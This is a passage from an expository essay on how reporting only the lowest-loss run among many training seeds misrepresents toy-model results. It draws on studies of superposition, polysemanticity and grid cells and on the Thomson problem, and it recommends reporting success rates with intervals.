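Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into the seed problem early. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a significance test gave p = 0.0016. (Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways,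 and some of these splits will look very different by chance.)

Henderson and colleagues criticized papers that pick the top few runs out of several, and recommended averaging over many seeds unless choosing the seed is explicitly part of the method. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), their own paper and every paper they reviewed used five seeds or fewer. If each run has a 6% chance of success, five runs would all fail 73% of the time.

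Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, takes a more favourable view of picking the best seed. He treats the seed as another setting to tune, like the learning rate, so he considers it safe to try several seeds and keep the best model. He also considers it safe to measure how much results vary between seeds. He considers it risky to use a single fixed seed, or to compare two architectures by changing only their seeds. The second is too limited a comparison because an architecture's performance also depends on all its other settings. Of 85 language-processing papers he read, 48 used one of these two risky practices.

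Bethard and Henderson et al. disagree less than they seem to, because their aims differ. Keeping the best seed is fine for someone who needs one good network, but finding out how a recipe behaves requires looking at all the seeds. In toy-model research, selecting the lowest-loss run suits the search for an optimum, while measuring a success rate is what Bethard calls sensitivity analysis. His objection to comparisons that vary only the seed also applies to toy models. The Game of Life studies showed that a success rate measured under one recipe is a poor basis for ranking architectures.

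Reporting has often fallen short of both aims. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave the best settings, but only 10% said how many trials the search had taken. In 2026, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* found that experiments in that field still most commonly used a single replication. Of the 83 cases with some repetition, 32 reported how much the results varied.

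Conference organizers now ask about some of this. In its *Reproducibility Checklist*, AAAI asks authors to state the number of runs behind each result and describe how they set the seeds. IJCAI, another large AI conference, asks for the number and range of values tried for each setting and the criterion for choosing the final one. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for 2021 already included the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

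A paper that keeps the best of "several" runs without giving the number would fail these requirements. But the thousand-run figures could meet them with the words "lowest loss of 1000 runs" in their captions and still omit the number of matching runs.

### The cost of restarts

A recipe with a low success rate can still be a good one if its runs are short, because training many copies may take less compute than training a few copies of something more reliable. Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, propose scoring methods by the total compute needed to get a success. They adapt a measure that John Koza introduced in 1992 for genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by selection.

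First, the researcher chooses an acceptable result and estimates P, the probability that a run reaches it within i steps. The number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

R = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − P), rounded up

The runs take i × R steps in total. Poli and Yilmaz then look for the learning rate and run length that minimize this total.

For example, suppose that runs of 10,000 steps succeed 6% of the time and runs of 40,000 steps succeed 20% of the time. To be nearly certain of at least one success, a researcher needs 75 short runs, or 750,000 steps, or 21 long runs, or 840,000 steps. Restarting often takes slightly fewer total steps here. A researcher who can recognize a success and stop there will need 1/P runs on average, or about 17 short ones.

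Poli and Yilmaz tested 11 kinds of model on five small classification problems, with 200 seeds for each setting. One run was usually enough up to a certain target accuracy, but above that the number of restarts needed rose steeply. A small ReLU network that classified E. coli proteins reached 96% accuracy on the training data in one run of about 500 steps. Reaching 99% took almost 500 runs and nearly 250,000 steps in total.

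Using many restarts was the way to reach the highest training accuracies with the least computation in over half of the 55 combinations of model and problem. Some of these combinations used linear models, whose loss has no spurious local minima. Their results differed between seeds because the runs were short or the steps were large, so a need for restarts doesn't prove that a model's loss has spurious local minima.

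Reaching the highest held-out accuracy of any run often took hundreds of restarts. Poli and Yilmaz call this accuracy the "cherry-picking limit" and advise treating the highest accuracy that one run reliably reaches as the realistic limit. Both numbers would be useful for toy models too, because they distinguish what a large search can find from what someone who trains a single copy should expect.

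The measure needs a good estimate of P. With 200 seeds, the smallest observable rate above zero is 0.5%, and Poli and Yilmaz caution that estimates are unreliable when P is near 0 or 1. Their lowest cost will also tend to be too low, because it is the minimum of noisy estimates over 39 learning rates and up to 500 run lengths, all made from the same seeds. Measuring the chosen recipe again with fresh seeds would correct this.

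### A specimen report

A full report on a set of toy-model runs needs the recipe, the number of runs, every final loss, the endpoints grouped by structure, the success rate with an interval, the match criterion, and some evidence of how the success rate depends on the recipe. Most of this fits in a short table.

The example report below is for six features in two dimensions. Chen and colleagues calculated the losses, but the recipe and the counts are invented for illustration.

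| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipe | Small random starting weights, Adam, learning rate 0.001, 20,000 steps |
| Runs | 50, fixed in advance, none discarded |
| Selection rule | Lowest loss |
| Match criterion, fixed in advance | Loss within 1% of 0.0482; neighbouring directions within 3° of 60° apart; rotation and relabelling allowed |
| Endpoints | Hexagon 3; pentagon with positive bias (5+) 31; pentagon 12; square with four working corners 4 |
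| Final losses | Lowest 0.0482, median 0.0618, mean 0.0660, highest 0.104; all 50 in a data file |
| Success rate | 6% (95% interval 1.3% to 16.6%) |
| Expected lowest loss | 0.0660 for one run, 0.0555 for the best of 10, 0.0488 for the best of 49 |
| Runs for a 95% chance of a hexagon | 49 (about 17 to 240, given the interval) |
| Half the learning rate | 4 of 50 (2.2% to 19.2%) |
| Starting weights ten times smaller | 0 of 50 (0% to 7.1%) |

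Without this table, the paper would show one hexagon and report that it had the lowest loss of 50 runs. The table shows that most runs ended at the 5+ arrangement, and that someone repeating the experiment with ten runs would have about an even chance of seeing no hexagon.

The last two rows are only a rough check of sensitivity. All three intervals overlap, so these runs don't show that either change made a difference. It would take about 360 runs per recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 6% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level. Fifty runs are enough to detect a large change, such as the one Bibin and Dereventsov found when they replaced ReLU with tanh.

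Sorting the endpoints by structure is more informative than listing their losses, since different structures can have similar losses. But the losses are a good place to start, because in a small model they usually form a few tight clusters, and the researcher can check the weights in each cluster instead of inspecting every run from scratch.

### Objections about cost and clutter

Anyone who reports the best of N runs can also report the success rate without training more networks, because counting the successes requires only the final weights of those N runs. The networks in Elhage and colleagues' thousand-run figures have 60 parameters each, so the final weights of all 1000 runs behind one panel come to 60,000 numbers, or about a quarter of a megabyte. Dodge and colleagues similarly note that their curves use results that researchers already have from tuning.

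Bajgar and colleagues criticize projects that can do many runs but use them to get a better-looking result instead of a more informative one. This describes lowest-loss selection in toy models fairly well, although researchers who use it usually have a good reason to look for the optimum.

The compute needed for many runs is an obstacle for large networks. Poli and Yilmaz needed 39,000 runs for each combination of model and problem, which is feasible only for tiny models. According to a copy of its *paper information checklist*, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, lets authors leave out error bars if they explain that producing them would take too much computation. That reason would seldom apply to toy models.

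Another complaint is that such requirements keep growing. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist. In 2021, the checklist had one question about statistics, on whether authors had reported error bars, for instance over random seeds. Recht calls this "not the worst question in the world", since it's worth checking whether a result is stable or varies wildly. He dislikes the later additions, which began in 2023 with a reference to statistical significance.

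His complaint is partly right, since a significance test would add little to a picture of a hexagon. But a success count is much closer to the question he accepts. Reporting "3 of 50 runs reached this arrangement" requires no statistical theory, and a reader who wants a confidence interval can calculate one from those two numbers.

The same short sentence also avoids most of the clutter. A figure can still show one clean polygon, with the count in its caption and the table in an appendix, where Delétang and colleagues put their averages.

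A small change to the recipe can alter the success rate, which is a reason to report the recipe with the rate and test a few variations. Omitting the rate because it is fragile would leave the result just as dependent on the recipe, and the next researcher would have to guess how many seeds to try.

Even for a researcher who cares only about the optimum, the number of runs that reached the lowest loss helps to judge whether the search was thorough. If 300 of 1000 runs reached it, the search at least found that solution easily. If only one did, the researcher was lucky to find it, and the search could easily have missed other equally rare solutions, one of which might have a lower loss.

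## When the usual run has a different structure from the best one

In the six-feature model, the hexagon and the pentagon have clearly different losses, but other toy models have structures whose losses differ only slightly or not at all. In those models, the lowest-loss run may reveal little about how most of the networks solve the problem.

### Neurons shared by accident

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network with more features than neurons has to use the same neuron for several features. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that polysemantic neurons can also form when the network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own, which they call incidental polysemanticity.

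They explain the mechanism in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. The network resembles the ReLU output model without biases, but has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n). Exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden neurons' activity. If Wᵢ is the list of weights connecting feature i to the m neurons, the loss is

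Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The first term is the error in reproducing the active feature, the second is the interference with other features, and the third is the penalty, whose strength is λ.

Giving each feature its own neuron removes all interference, but two features can also share a neuron without interfering if their weights are equal and opposite. This is the antipodal pair again, and it makes no errors here because two features are never active together. The penalty is also the same for both arrangements, because each feature uses one weight of the same size in both. Their losses are exactly equal, so selecting the lowest loss can't favour separate neurons.

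Chance decides which features share. Each feature starts with small random weights to all m neurons. Apart from a constant factor, training pushes each weight up by (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) times its size, while the penalty pushes it down by λ whatever its size. A weight therefore grows only if it is larger than

λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

Smaller weights shrink to zero. As they disappear, ‖Wᵢ‖² gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, eliminating more weights until only one is left. It usually belongs to the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

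Sometimes two features have their largest starting weights at the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them soon loses its connection to that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, so nothing pushes the features onto different neurons.

The expected number of shared neurons follows from this. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The two features in a pair have their largest weights at the same neuron with probability 1/m, and the signs are opposite half of the time. The expected number is therefore

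n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, this gives about 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and about 4 in a network with 4,096. The researchers trained networks across this range and found that the number of shared neurons did fall in proportion to 1/m, with a constant close to 1/4. The agreement is reassuring because the derivation is partly informal. It assumes that the weight that starts largest also ends up largest, although interference can prevent this.

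Sharing is hard to avoid by adding neurons. The expected number of shared neurons would fall to one only at about 16,000 neurons. With 4,096, only about 2% of networks would have no shared neurons, if collisions are roughly independent. Someone who trained 1,000 networks of this size and published the tidiest would have about 20 with no shared neurons to choose from. The published network would be at a global minimum, but so would many networks with shared neurons.

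The result depends on features never being active together. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were sometimes active at the same time. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that it would be worth varying how often they do. In the earlier calculation for two features, if each is independently active with probability p, sharing a neuron adds p²/3 to the expected squared error. At p = 1%, that is only about 0.00003 per pair. The loss would then favour separate neurons, but noise in the measurement could easily hide the difference.

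Lecomte et al. found that noise in the neurons can make features share a neuron, just as the L1 penalty can. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network had too few neurons to give each feature its own. Shi et al. make this point in their survey and treat recovering more features than the network has dimensions as stronger evidence.

### Similar losses, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found networks that differed much more in their neurons than in their losses. Their main task starts with 512 features, of which eight are active on average. A fixed random projection compresses them into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons has to recover the original features. They activated the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9%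 of its total response.

Jermyn and colleagues trained networks at different learning rates. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two each, for a total of 513 monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Yet the losses levelled off at about the same value. Jermyn and colleagues describe the losses as the same in one place and as slightly lower at high learning rates in another.

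Even a slight difference in loss can determine which structure is selected. If the more monosemantic networks really have a slightly lower loss, keeping the lowest-loss run will select one of them nearly every time. If the losses are equal, or differ by less than the measurement error, it will select a structure more or less at random.

Readers would then see only the kind of network that Jermyn and colleagues could explain. In the most monosemantic networks, a monosemantic neuron filters out weak signals for its feature, which are probably interference, and passes on strong ones. About 65 polysemantic neurons together add a small, nearly linear correction. The researchers couldn't work out what the most polysemantic networks were doing, even though those networks recovered the features about as well.

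These networks show that the starting point matters, but they don't show how often each structure appears under one training setup, because they differed in learning rate as well as in their random starts. Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, so the researchers started all the biases near −1. At first no neuron was active and the gradient was zero. They slowly shrank the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, then stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. With this change, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with similar or slightly lower loss.

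Which start gave the lower loss depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with biases near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

The negative start usually produced more monosemantic neurons. Selecting by loss would therefore favour the more polysemantic networks in the middle row and the more monosemantic ones in the last row. Someone who compared only the lowest-loss networks might see a sudden change in how networks represent features, even though both kinds of network occurred on both sides of the change, with similar losses.

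Losses did differ between structures on another task, in which the network had to recover the absolute difference between two sets of features. More monosemantic networks had lower losses. Starting with negative biases was no longer enough, and several networks stayed largely polysemantic. Shrinking the biases more slowly produced more monosemantic networks, perhaps because this harder task takes longer to learn. A researcher could rank the structures by loss on this task, but a run not selected for low loss might well have the worse one.

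A network's structure can keep changing after its loss levels off. When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising because the network was still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the average loss. Two runs with almost the same loss could therefore have different structures because one had trained for longer. When the features were equally common, the structure mostly stopped changing when the loss did. Jermyn and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the different structures are separate minima, with no path of constant loss between them.

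### Networks that track position without grid cells

The largest dispute over how often training produces an expected structure comes from neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, each fire at one or a few places. Researchers think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

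In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to take the velocity of a simulated animal and output the activity of simulated place cells. Many of the hidden units developed regular hexagonal firing patterns, and they offered a theory of why these patterns are optimal.

The theory replaces the recurrent network with a simpler problem. Each hidden unit has a fixed map of where it fires, and one layer of weights turns these maps into place-cell activity. Suppose that the maps are orthogonal and the weights always take their best values. If G contains the maps and Σ contains the correlations in place-cell activity between positions, the error is lowest when the maps

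maximize Tr(GᵀΣG), subject to GᵀG = I

The solution consists of the patterns along which place-cell activity varies most. If the correlation between activity at two positions depends only on the displacement between them, these patterns are waves, like evenly spaced stripes. Waves with the best spacing are about equally good in every direction. Requiring firing rates to be nonnegative favours combining three waves whose directions form an equilateral triangle, and their sum peaks on a triangular lattice.

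This only works for certain place cells. If each one has a bell-shaped region of activity (a Gaussian target), the strongest pattern is uniform, with no stripes. A centre-surround target, in which a ring of inhibition surrounds the bump, gives the strongest pattern a definite spacing. In Sorscher and colleagues' experiments, three architectures developed hexagonal grids with centre-surround targets and a nonnegativity constraint.

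In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how general such results are by training more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, optimizer, target, seed and other settings. A network passed the tracking test if its average error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

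Most of the networks learned to track position, but few passed the lenient test for grid cells. The researchers had concentrated their search around settings known to produce grids, so a broader search would probably have found an even smaller share. This share is not a success rate, because it combines results from many different training setups.

The choice of target mattered most. Networks trained to output coordinates or Gaussian place cells didn't develop grid cells. The successful networks mainly used a difference of softmaxes, a centre-surround target made by subtracting one normalized bump from another. When the simulated place cells had varying sizes and several firing locations, as real ones often do, the networks tracked position just as well but formed no grid cells.

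Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts grids for a narrow range of difference-of-Gaussians targets, another centre-surround type. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks within that range, and only one had better grid scores than networks trained on a difference of softmaxes. Two more networks with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly. One success in three gives a 95% interval of 0.8% to 91% for the success rate at that setting, so the rate is almost unknown. But the three runs show that the seed alone can determine whether a network that tracks position well also develops a clear grid.

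Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group argued that their theory already explained when grids appear and when they don't, that grids were robust to the width of the difference-of-softmaxes target, and that Gaussian targets could produce grids with the right settings. They also released code in which Gaussian targets produced square grids.

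Schaeffer and colleagues answered each point with more experiments. The reply had varied the target width only between 11 and 13 cm. When they varied it from 8 to 20 cm, grids still appeared at some widths and not at others, even in networks as large as those in the reply. The code for Gaussian targets used a different architecture and heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Reducing the dropout removed the square grids without making the network worse at tracking position.

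They objected that researchers had chosen targets that produce grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration, and they rejected the description of this criticism as a complaint about fine-tuning. The published version of Sorscher and colleagues' paper gives some support to both sides. Its short summary says that centre-surround outputs are essential, but its highlights mention only path integration and nonnegative firing.

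In an appendix to the 2023 answer, Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether gradient descent generally finds the optimum in Sorscher and colleagues' theory, and conclude from their simulations that it doesn't. That may be right, but the failures aren't necessarily spurious minima. The derivation assumes orthogonal maps, whereas trained networks contain several units with the same grid spacing and position. It also leaves out the recurrent network's task of updating its position. A network without grids might be stuck above its lowest loss, or it might have found a good solution to a problem that the derivation doesn't describe.

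In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the dispute. They consider sensitivity to parameters interesting but "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use the parameters that work. They see the unrealistic centre-surround targets as a more serious problem. Their argument about parameters is a reasonable defence of a theory about brains, which evolution may have tuned, but it gives less support to the claim that a training task produces grid cells by itself.

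They also describe work showing that standard recurrent networks can track position without their grid cells. Other units, whose firing forms parallel bands, seem to do most of the tracking. This may explain why good tracking is a poor guide to whether a network has grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington, who have proposed their own theory, nevertheless conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when the task combines path integration, a suitable encoding of position and biological constraints such as low, nonnegative firing rates. They add that the exact necessary conditions are still unclear.

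### Counting structures across ten seeds

In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) report how much the number of grid cells varies between seeds. They trained a recurrent network of 2,048 neurons to predict its next sensory input from its own movements and partly masked, noisy observations. The task includes no place-cell targets, but the trained network has both place-like and grid-like units.

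The network they describe in most detail has 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like units. Ten networks with different seeds had these averages:

| Type of unit | Network described in detail | Mean of ten seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-like | 58 | 30.0 | 19.2 |
| Place-like | 307 | 299.4 | 4.9 |

The network described in detail has close to the average number of place-like units but nearly twice the average number of grid-like units, so a reader who saw only that network would expect too many grid-like units.

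Part of the variation may come from how grid-like units are counted. Wang and colleagues count a unit as grid-like if its grid score is above 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the count to 542, which includes units whose lattice is distorted near the walls. They also report that all the networks developed periodic units that looked like grid cells. The seeds may therefore differ more in how regular the grids are than in whether grids form at all.

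The variation between seeds also affects the comparison between models with and without Dale's law, the constraint that each neuron's outgoing connections must all excite or all inhibit. The main model follows this law. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the number of grid cells fell from 58 to 3. But 3 is about as far below the ten-seed average as 58 is above it, so the drop may overstate the typical effect. The remaining units had irregular stripes or several peaks, which suggests that the constraint does matter. Training ten seeds without it would give a better estimate of how much.

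They also trained 1,000 networks with different levels of noise, masking and memory decay. Place cells appeared in nearly all of them, while grid-like patterns were more common at higher noise and did not form when too much of the input was masked. They ran each combination of settings once, with its own seed. This is good for finding broad trends across combinations, but it can't separate the effect of a particular setting from that of its seed.

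### When the best run is representative

The lowest-loss run is most misleading when a rare structure has a small but consistent advantage. Suppose that 5% of runs end in one structure and 95% in another, and that the rare one always has a loss 0.1% lower. A paper that shows only the best of 100 runs will show the rare structure 99.4% of the time. If the losses are exactly equal, measurement noise determines which run ranks lowest, and the paper will show the rare structure only about 5% of the time.

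Typical and best runs agree more often when training can correct an unlucky start. Two features with the same sign at one neuron interfere, so the gradient separates them. Features with opposite signs can stay together because they produce no error. The dead output in the pentagon also receives no gradient, although in that case a better arrangement exists. Both arrangements arise by chance early in training and persist because no small change to the weights would reduce the loss.

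How closely seeds agree also depends on what the researcher measures. Wang and colleagues' networks agree on the number of place-like units to within about 2%, but the standard deviation for grid-like units is 64% of the mean. Seeds that match closely on one measure therefore may not match on another. Elhage and colleagues described their typical solutions as "often similar", but that description needs a stated measure of similarity.

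A small random sample of the other runs can help show whether the best run is typical. If ten runs chosen without regard to loss or appearance all have the same structure as the best one, a researcher can be 95% confident that at least 74% of runs under that recipe do. If only two of the ten have it, the best run is not representative of what training usually produces, however small the difference in loss.

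## What a match with the lowest-loss run shows

Suppose a researcher calculates that a hexagon is the best way to store six features in two dimensions, trains 1,000 networks, and finds that the one with the lowest loss is a hexagon. The researcher could offer that match as evidence for four claims, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. No other weights have a lower loss than the hexagon.
2. Training can reach the hexagon.
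3. Training usually reaches the hexagon.
4. Trained networks form hexagons because the hexagon has the lowest loss.

The match shows that training can reach the hexagon, because one run did. It also gives some support to the claim that no other weights have a lower loss, since 1,000 runs failed to find any. It gives almost no evidence about what training usually produces, because even a recipe that reaches the hexagon once in 19,500 runs on average would have a 5% chance of producing the match in 1,000 runs.

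The match gives the causal claim almost no support, because the researcher could have produced it by selecting the lowest-loss run. Suppose that half of all runs end in a pentagon and half in two antipodal pairs, whatever the data. As the researcher makes one feature rarer, the loss of the pairs falls below that of the pentagon. Ten runs will nearly always include both arrangements, so the lowest-loss run will switch from the pentagon to the pairs at the calculated crossing point. The figure would follow the calculated optimum closely even though the loss had no influence on which arrangement a run ended in.

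The five-feature experiment by Elhage and colleagues has this design. Their plot of the rejected runs shows that some networks still form pentagons after pairs have become the arrangement with lower loss. In those runs, at least, lower loss alone did not determine which structure formed.

### A search from many starting points

The 1,000 runs make more sense as a search for the lowest loss. Starting from many points and keeping the lowest result is a standard method in global optimization, the study of finding the lowest point of a function with many valleys. In *Global Optimization*, Törn measures a problem's difficulty partly by the share of the search area from which descent leads to the global minimum. The chance that N random starts all miss that area follows the same formula as the chance that N training runs all fail.

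A well-studied example is the Thomson problem, which asks how to place N equal charges on a sphere so that their total energy, the sum of 1/distance over all pairs, is as low as possible. Elhage and colleagues noticed that their own model leads to a similar problem. Suppose that only one feature is active at a time, all features are equally important and have unit length, and the biases are zero. The loss is then proportional to

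Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

so the features behave like points on a sphere that repel each other when they are less than 90 degrees apart. Some of the shapes in their trained networks, such as the tetrahedron and the square antiprism, are also solutions to the original Thomson problem.

Searches like this have missed global minima in the Thomson problem. According to *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem* (2025), Altschuler and collaborators used a new optimization method to find low-energy configurations for selected numbers of charges up to 83. Erber and Hockney soon found configurations with lower energies for some of those numbers, so the earlier ones were not global minima. They also pointed out that the number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of charges.

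After months of computational experiments, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory were still finding new stable configurations. They used techniques based on the Good–Turing method to estimate how many they had missed. In its simplest form, this method estimates the chance that the next run will end in a new structure by dividing the number of structures seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 toy networks ended in 40 different structures, 12 of which appeared only once, the next run would have about a 1.2% chance of ending in a new one. The estimate indicates whether the search is nearly complete, but not whether a new structure would have a higher or lower loss. Researchers can make this estimate only if they record where every run ended.

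Searches have done well with small numbers of charges. For fewer than about 100 charges, groups using different methods agree on the lowest energies. For seven charges, the best arrangement found by searching was a pentagonal bipyramid, a ring of five charges with one more at each pole. Kuznetsov and Sahinidis certified it as optimal to within numerical tolerance, and *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson* (2026) proves that it is the only global minimum. *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (2026) reports that other recent work has resolved the problem for nine, ten and thirty-two charges. For thousands of charges, the best known energies are still provisional. *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles* (2026) says its researchers will keep updating a public database with the lowest minima they find.

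Agreement between different methods is better evidence than agreement between seeds, because all the seeds of one recipe can miss the same solution. Someone who only wants to find the optimum is therefore more likely to find a lower loss, if there is one, by varying the optimizer and the size of the starting weights and by starting some runs from hand-built arrangements. Such a search would no longer measure a success rate.

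### A solution that was not on the list

The two-feature model shows how a derivation can miss the optimum. Tom McGrath's exact solution of the version without a bias covers every pair of weights, not only the three candidates that Elhage and colleagues compared. He treated the zero values of inactive features separately and replaced each ReLU with an integral over the inputs that make its argument positive. The resulting loss surface has the extra minimum mentioned earlier, at W = (1/√2, 1/√2).

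Its loss is easy to check. With these weights, both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each is wrong by half the difference between the features, and the total squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. If p is again the probability that a feature is active, the mean of each feature's square is p/3 and the mean of x₁x₂ is p²/4. The expected loss is therefore

½(p/3 + p/3 − 2 × p²/4) = p/3 − p²/4

The new solution's loss is always lower than the p/3 from storing a single feature, and it is lower than the antipodal pair's p²/3 when p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. If the antipodal weights have their optimal length instead of length 1, this threshold rises to 0.58. When features are active 80% of the time, the new solution has a loss of 0.107, half the 0.213 of the best candidate on the list.

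A few training runs without a bias would have found the equal-weight solution. If both weights start with the same sign, neither ReLU has a negative input, so the network is effectively linear. Gradient descent with small steps then takes small starting weights to the equal-weight solution, whatever the value of p. Half of random starts have matching signs, so ten runs would include at least one such start with 99.9% probability. At p = 0.8, that run would have shown that the derived optimum was wrong.

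When features are rare, the same starts lead to a much worse solution. At p = 0.05, the equal-weight solution is still a local minimum, but its loss is 0.0160, about 19 times that of the antipodal pair. At least half of all runs would end there. The best of ten runs would almost certainly be an antipodal pair, matching the derivation, and readers couldn't tell from it that most runs may have ended at the worse solution. In this two-weight network, then, the derived optimum is right and training can reach it, but often doesn't.

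With a trainable bias, the equal-weight solution is no longer a local minimum, because a small rotation of the weights with a matching change in the biases lowers the loss. Its loss is then the same as that of storing one feature and always outputting the other's average. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for this comparison had biases, which may be why they hadn't come across McGrath's solution.

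McGrath noted that some global minima have small basins. This is a particular problem near a transition between two arrangements, because some diagrams use the best of a few runs to locate the transition. If the newly optimal arrangement is hard to reach, the best run will still have the old one for some distance past the true transition. The number of runs therefore matters most near the transitions, which these diagrams are meant to show.

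An incomplete list of candidates can contain the optimum, but it can also omit it. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements and left out the one that stores all three features jointly. When the features are equal, that arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the triangle the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features.

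With unit lengths and no bias, the triangle is in fact worse than an arrangement on their list. When two features are active, each output falls short by its own feature's value or half of the other's, whichever is smaller. The mean square of this shortfall is 1/16, so the expected error for the pair is 1/8. When all three features are active, the expected error is 1/2. The total is

3p²(1 − p)/8 + p³/2 = 3p²/8 + p³/8

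which is above p²/3 for every p. An antipodal pair with the third feature at right angles to it has a loss of exactly p²/3. At p = 0.05, the triangle's loss is 14% higher, so leaving it out did no harm there.

### Whether the optimum exists

A match between the best run and the derived optimum proves less than it may seem to, but it does more than confirm that the optimum exists, which is seldom in doubt. In the two-weight model, the loss varies continuously and grows without limit as the weights get large, so some pair of weights must have the lowest loss. An exception is a network that keeps improving as its weights grow, such as the sigmoid networks on the flattened XOR problem, where no finite weights may attain the lowest possible loss.

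A researcher can find the loss of a given configuration without training a network, by setting the weights by hand and calculating it, as Chen and colleagues did for the hexagon. Starting a single training run at those weights will also show whether the configuration is stable or whether a slightly different one has a lower loss.

Training many networks from random starts tests two other things. One is whether any run reaches a lower loss than the derived optimum. If one does, and its loss is also lower on fresh data, the derivation is wrong, however rare the run is and however the researcher found it. *Emergent phases of superposition* gives an example, in which ordinary runs of wide networks reached a lower loss than predicted. If no run reaches a lower loss, the result supports the derivation, because a lower loss would have refuted it.

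A match also shows that at least one run reached the derived configuration. Every run can fail to reach it even when the calculation is correct, as happened in all 64 of Springer and Kenyon's runs for two steps of the Game of Life.

How much a match adds depends on what the researcher already knew. If a student network can copy its teacher exactly, the lowest possible loss is known to be zero, so the best run tests only whether training can reach it. If the derivation compares only a few natural-looking candidates, the runs are more useful as a search for a lower loss than as a test of whether training can reach the predicted solution.

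### Reasons for keeping the best run

One defence of selecting the lowest-loss run is that stalled runs are irrelevant if the research question is which solution has the lowest loss. This is reasonable for much of *Toy Models of Superposition*, because the phase diagrams and the five-feature experiment are about when one arrangement achieves a lower loss than another.

But Elhage and colleagues also draw conclusions about what training produces. They describe their main contribution as showing directly that "superposition occurs in artificial neural networks given a relatively natural setup", and suggest that it may also occur in practice. Companies don't train a thousand copies of a large language model and keep the best one, so the optimum of a toy model is relevant to real networks only if ordinary training tends to get near it.

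That conclusion doesn't depend on selection. "Toy Models of Superposition" bases its first demonstration on a few networks trained at different levels of sparsity, and mentions no selection among seeds. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced similar plots "with very little fuss", along with plots of feature geometry and of sudden changes during training. Others also reproduced the basic results, all with their own code. If superposition appeared only in rare runs, some of these researchers would probably have had trouble finding it. The replications are much less informative about the finer structure in the thousand-run figures.

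A second defence, which several findings support, is that stalling is peculiar to very small networks. Henighan and colleagues found that models with more than three hidden dimensions were much less sensitive to the seed, and ten seeds gave nearly the same loss in models with 10,000 features. When Elhage and colleagues moved from 20 features in five dimensions to 80 features in 20, the result looked like a rescaled version of the smaller one.

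A large network also contains many small arrangements, so a single run can be informative about how often training produces each. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

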